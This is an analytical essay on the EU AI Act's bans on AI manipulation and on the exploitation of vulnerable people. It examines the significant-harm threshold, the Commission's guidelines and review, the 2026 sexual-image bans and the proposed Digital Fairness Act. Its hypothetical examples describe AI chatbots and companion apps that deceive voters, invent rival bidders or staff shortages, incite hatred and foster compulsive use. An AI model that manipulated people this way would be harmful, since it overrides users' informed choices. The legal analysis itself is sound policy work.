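Suppose a companion app keeps a teenager awake for an extra 20 minutes every night. No single night does much damage, but over a year the teenager loses about 120 hours of sleep. Under the Act, an authority can assess the whole year and no longer needs to identify one serious event. Most of the difficulty of proof remains, because the authority must still establish that the app caused the loss of sleep, and a longer period brings more alternative explanations, such as exams or trouble at home.

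It is also uncertain whether harm from different companies' products can be counted together. In *Waddenvereniging*, the authorities had to consider cockle fishing together with other projects. By analogy, an authority could consider together four apps that each reduce the same teenager's sleep by 20 minutes. But it would be harsh to fine one provider for harm that is significant only because of the other three apps. It would be fairer to treat those apps as context, and hold a provider responsible if it could foresee that many of its users were already short of sleep.

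### Children and other vulnerable people

The European Commission takes a stricter view of harm to the groups the exploitation ban protects. In paragraph 115, it says a risk that is acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children and other vulnerable people, and it recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and potential for significant harm.

One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses AI to give each child unpredictable rewards and so encourage compulsive play. The possible consequences include too little exercise and sleep, worse eyesight, poor concentration and lower marks at school. These can impair a child's development and last into adulthood, though in an adult some of them might be seen as ordinary drawbacks of a hobby. For older people, the Commission's example is AI systems that target them with unnecessary insurance or deceptive investments,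 which may lead to lost savings, debt and emotional distress.

Vulnerability is thus a condition of the exploitation ban and also makes it easier for harm to qualify as significant. This is reasonable as long as authorities distinguish between being easy to influence and being easy to hurt. A wealthy man of 85 may be an easy target for a scam yet barely notice the loss of EUR 2,000, while the same loss could mean eviction for a single parent on benefits. Authorities should check whether the vulnerability made the harm worse rather than assume that it did.

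The precautionary approach can be reconciled with the Commission's advice to interpret the bans narrowly if that advice applies to the meaning of Article 5 and precaution applies to uncertain facts, such as the long-term effects of companion apps on children. An authority could then insist on serious harm but accept incomplete scientific evidence that children are likely to suffer it.

### People who never used the system

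Both bans cover harm to the person whose behaviour the system distorts and to "another person", but only the manipulation ban mentions groups. In paragraph 120, the European Commission reads the two bans consistently, so under both, authorities should also consider harm to groups and to people the system did not affect directly.

Suppose a chatbot targets users who are deep in debt, feeds them hatred of a minority and drives three of them to attack strangers. The exploitation ban can apply even if the attackers are unhurt and the strangers have never used the chatbot, because each injured stranger counts as "another person". The attackers decided to commit a crime, but that decision is the behaviour the chatbot distorted.

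The Commission's consistent reading matters more if nobody turns violent. Suppose 100,000 users instead become openly hostile to the minority, whose members face frequent insults and begin to avoid public places. Even if each insult is minor, the effect on the group is serious. The exploitation ban covers this harm to the group as such only under the Commission's reading. Recital 29 supports that reading, since it refers to groups of persons immediately after describing the exploitation of vulnerabilities. A company could reply that the legislators included groups in one ban and left them out of the next, and that a recital cannot add what an article omits. Because the fines are so high, a court might well take this argument seriously.

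Some third parties fall outside both bans however badly they are harmed. The Commission gives AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material as an example of significant harm under the exploitation ban. The children depicted are clearly harmed, but they may never have come into contact with the system, and it need not have distorted anybody's behaviour. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) has since added a separate prohibition to Article 5, covering certain AI systems that generate this material or intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals refer to potentially serious and lasting psychological harm, and to the protection of individuals and society.

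### Harm to society

Neither of the two older bans lists society among the possible victims. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats higher healthcare costs, lost productivity, social polarisation and entrenched discrimination as wider consequences of harm to people. Because it also says that the effects on individuals must be significant, social harm can strengthen a case but probably cannot meet the threshold alone.

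An election is a hard test of this view. Suppose a chatbot deceives 50,000 voters about a candidate and changes the result. The damage to democracy is grave, yet no voter has lost money or fallen ill. The list of harms in recital 29 is open, so an authority might argue that each voter suffered significant harm by losing a free and informed vote. But then the distorted decision would be the harm, and the separate harm condition would have no purpose. The authority would have a stronger case if the deception also led to a separate harm, such as violence against election workers.

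## Whether a ban on manipulation should depend on significant harm

A chatbot that deceives 50,000 voters may fall outside both bans because none of them has lost money or fallen ill. That is an odd result for rules meant to protect free choice, and it leads to the main objection to the threshold, which has three premises:

1. The bans exist to protect people's autonomy and dignity.
2. Manipulation can violate both without causing significant harm.
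3. Other EU law does not fully cover the manipulation that remains.

If all three are true, the threshold defeats part of the purpose of the bans.

Paragraph 59 of the European Commission's guidelines bases the bans on individual autonomy and human dignity. In its first annual review of Article 5, published on 20 May 2026, the Commission wrote that the banned practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and EU values". If manipulation is wrong by its nature, it seems strange to make its illegality depend on its consequences. But the review also calls these practices especially harmful, and paragraph 59 also mentions well-being, so the threshold does serve one of the bans' purposes.

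Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued for the second premise in 2021, when they objected that the draft permitted manipulative systems that were unlikely to harm an individual. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes a related point about consumer law. People may enjoy an engaging service, but their enjoyment is little evidence that they want a company to keep testing how to hold them online longer than they intended.

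The third premise is the most disputed. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but argues that it has not stopped such design from spreading because regulators must prove unfairness through complex assessments. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends reversing the burden of proof, so that traders must show that their designs do not exploit consumers' vulnerability. Both points concern how well consumer law works, but there is also a gap in its coverage, which matters more for the AI Act.

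### Fines and the narrow reading

Defenders of the threshold can point to the fines, which are the Commission's reason for reading Article 5 narrowly.

This is a good reason to resolve an unclear word in a company's favour, but a weaker reason for having the threshold at all. The legislators could have banned all manipulation that materially distorts behaviour and set a lower maximum fine where no significant harm was likely. The Act already sets a lower maximum, EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaches of many of its other obligations. The Commission has since proposed heavy fines for manipulation without this threshold. Its proposed Digital Fairness Act would let it fine traders up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

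The narrow reading is also in tension with the precautionary approach to vulnerable people. Precaution deals with uncertain harm, so it cannot make up for the threshold when the harm is certain and small. Suppose a homework app manipulates nine-year-olds into nagging their parents for EUR 5 stickers. The harm is known, and it is not significant. Consumer law, by contrast, bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it, whatever the price.

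### Lawful persuasion and harmless manipulation

A second defence is that advertising and other ordinary persuasion must stay lawful. Paragraphs 127 to 133 of the guidelines distinguish them from manipulation. Persuasion has open aims, uses accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and exploits people's biases or weaknesses. An estate agent's chatbot persuades a buyer by mentioning the good school nearby, but deceives the buyer if it invents a rival bidder.

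None of this depends on harm, so without the threshold the chatbot that mentions the school would still be lawful, because it uses no prohibited technique and leaves the buyer better informed. The threshold does give companies a margin of safety in borderline cases, such as a fitness app that praises its users extravagantly to keep them exercising. But a strict reading of "appreciably impairing" could give them much the same protection.

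Cases of harmless manipulation are a better argument for the threshold. Suppose a care robot tells a woman with dementia that her late husband will be home soon, because otherwise she refuses to eat. The robot deceives her, exploits her disability and changes her behaviour, but she is better off because she eats. Some carers would object to the lie, but few people would want to ban the robot from the EU market for it. An exception for informed consent would not help, because she may be unable to give it.

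This supports requiring some harm, but not necessarily *significant* harm. A rule that bans manipulation only when it leaves people worse off would permit the robot and still prohibit the invented bidder.

### Who is left without protection

The threshold matters less if other laws cover manipulation that falls below it. Paragraphs 135 to 140 of the guidelines discuss several such laws, including consumer, data protection and platform law, and none of them requires significant harm.

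On paper, these laws protect an ordinary user of a companion app quite well. For example, the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found may already be unlawful under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, even if the app is free. The directive covers only transactional decisions, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that interpretations of it now treat continuing to use a service as such a decision.

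The position is different for people who are not acting as consumers:

- An employer's scheduling chatbot invents staff shortages so that a courier gives up her free Saturdays.
- A town council's chatbot falsely tells a resident that appeals against parking fines almost never succeed, so he pays EUR 60 that he did not owe.
- A political party's chatbot frightens a voter into staying at home on election day.
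- A supplier's chatbot pressures a café owner into buying more expensive accounting software than she needs.

The directive protects none of them, and platform law does not help much either. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms, which make their users' content available to the public. A chatbot that answers one person in private is usually not an online platform.

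Data protection law applies to all four if the chatbot processes their personal data. It can stop the party from using a voter's health records to find out what frightens her. But it regulates the use of data, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a council chatbot that tells everyone the same falsehood.

These people still have some protection. The courier can rely on employment law and the resident on administrative law, and EU law also regulates political advertising and misleading advertising to businesses. Much of this protection varies from country to country, and it was not designed for conversational manipulation. Article 5 also covers non-consumers if the harm is large, for example when the council's chatbot talks a family out of claiming housing benefit and they lose their home.

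So the third premise is true, but mainly for moderate harm outside consumer transactions. Adding a prohibition with lower fines to cover that gap would make more sense than removing the threshold from Article 5. Removing it would also subject every deceptive sales chatbot to more rules and fines on top of those in consumer law.

### The 2026 bans on sexual images

The EU's legislators have since banned AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material without requiring proof that a victim suffered significant harm. These prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

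*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes two prohibitions. The first covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that depicts an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It does not apply if the person's consent is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The second covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent, although national law may provide a defence for purposes such as medicine or science.

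Both prohibitions apply only if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make it a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. A deployer breaches them by using a system to produce such material.

According to Radel-Cormann, the prohibitions "also apply" if a system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such material, taking into account foreseeable misuse, and to correct observed or reported misuse. The lack of safeguards could be a separate ground for a ban or an additional condition where the material is merely foreseeable. The difference may be small in practice, because if an image generator's safeguards reliably block such pictures, the pictures are hardly a reproducible outcome.

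The express reference to safeguards could affect how courts read the two older bans, which do not mention them. A court could now reason that the legislators know how to make safeguards part of a ban and chose not to do so in those two.

This design would be hard to copy for manipulation in general. Legislators could assume that sexual images made without consent are harmful, but some manipulation is not, as in the care robot example. Manipulation is also harder to prove. An authority can test an image generator by entering prompts and looking at the results, but it cannot tell from a chatbot's reply alone whether the reply distorted anyone's decision. The design would work better for specific techniques, such as imitating a relative's voice to ask for money.

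The European Commission also concluded in its review that neither older ban covers systems that produce sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, which include such material as an example. The gap that led to the new prohibitions therefore came from the requirement that a system distort behaviour, and is not evidence that the harm threshold was too high.

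### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the directive's substance and adds rules on deceptive interfaces (dark patterns) and addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in this proposal and in another recent proposal on children's online safety, the KIDS Act.

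Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, the wording resembles the Digital Services Act's, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover the provider of a consumer chatbot even if the service is not a platform.

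An annex to the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add more. The ten include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a press account of the draft, describes the AI interactions as AI systems simulating a human relationship to keep users engaged. Two other articles cover AI agents that conclude contracts for consumers.

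| Rule | Effect on behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Material distortion that appreciably impairs an informed decision | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely |
| AI Act, 2026 bans on sexual images | None | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Interface likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort economic behaviour | None |
| Digital Fairness Act, listed dark patterns | None | None |
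| Digital Fairness Act, Article 13, on personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers | None | Harm reasonably likely |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Feature can encourage compulsive or excessive use | None |

Article 13 is the closest comparison with the exploitation ban. It protects minors and vulnerable consumers and uses the phrase "reasonably likely to cause harm", without the word "significant". Its harm threshold is therefore lower, but the article applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, which the AI Act does not require.

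The proposal might also help lonely adults, whom the exploitation ban leaves out. The proposal's test of vulnerability includes any circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Severe loneliness could qualify, though a company would no doubt argue that its users' loneliness was less severe.

Article 17 drops the harm condition, but its remedy is weak, because traders would mostly just have to let users switch the features off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that consumers opt in. A company might also present its off switch as a defence to manipulation that Article 10 prohibits anyway.

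Patrick Grady of the technology think tank ITIF (2026) objects that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could equally describe books or television. The second point is a real difficulty, because use is excessive only by some standard. The obvious standards are whether it harms users and whether it exceeds what they intended. If authorities choose harm, they will face many of the same questions as under the AI Act. Users' intentions would suit a law about autonomy better and be easier to measure, because a company can ask people how long they meant to stay.

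The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent EUR 13.7 billion a year in consumer detriment, including the value of lost time. An extra hour spent in an app therefore counts as a loss in consumer policy, but it would rarely amount to significant harm under Article 5.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) limits the new rules to practices by businesses towards consumers, so the proposal will not help the courier, the resident, the voter or the café owner even if it becomes law. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the regulation would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

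### The Commission's first review

Article 5 can change only through new legislation. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission set two conditions for considering a change. New or emerging AI practices not covered by Article 5 must undermine EU values or fundamental rights, and gaps must remain despite other EU law. Neither condition mentions significant harm, so critics of the threshold could argue for a change under these conditions. However, they would also have to show that the manipulation is especially harmful and abusive, which the Commission expects of any practice added to the list of prohibitions.

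Most member states present at the consultation saw no need to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They thought it was too early, since authorities could not yet enforce the bans and there were few concrete cases. This was reasonable at the time, but the meeting on the prohibitions took place in May 2025, a year before the review appeared.

The Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation in the summer of 2025. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed adding to the list of prohibitions. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the list, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people support the threshold.

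Several respondents raised dark patterns and addictive design, and concerns about AI companions and mental-health chatbots recurred. The Commission replied that the two bans already cover the most harmful cases and that other laws may cover the rest, but it acknowledged that most self-help chatbots that are not medical devices also fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. It promised to monitor both areas. The Commission left the objection to the threshold largely unanswered, because critics are concerned with the less harmful cases.

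To find evidence of actual harm, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. About 30% merited closer analysis, and roughly two thirds of those potentially concerned Article 5, which bans other practices as well as manipulation. Besides sexual deepfakes, the Commission singled out scams and financial fraud. The bans may cover these if the financial harm is significant, and the Commission intends to watch how member states interpret that requirement.

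The database is a poor guide to manipulation below the threshold. It collects harms and near misses, mostly from media reports, and journalists are unlikely to cover minor effects such as a chatbot keeping someone talking for an extra half hour. Surveys of users and audits of popular apps would be more informative for later reviews.

### Enforcement and the large chatbots

There is still very little public practice on the threshold. In May 2026 the European Commission reported a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions, and market surveillance authorities have had most of their powers only since 2 August. Any decision they have made with those powers is at most four months old, which is too recent to have settled how significant harm is interpreted. National courts could act earlier, because people can rely on the bans directly in court, but a claimant would face the same difficulties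 of proof as an authority.

Enforcement against the largest chatbots depends heavily on the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under Article 75 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, as with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making this competence exclusive, and Radel-Cormann reports that the amendments adopted in 2026 clarify the Office's competences. National authorities would normally oversee a companion app that runs on another company's model.

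This division could affect how the threshold develops. The AI Office is likely to follow the Commission's narrow reading. National authorities are freer to depart from it, and they will probably see many of the smaller companion apps first.
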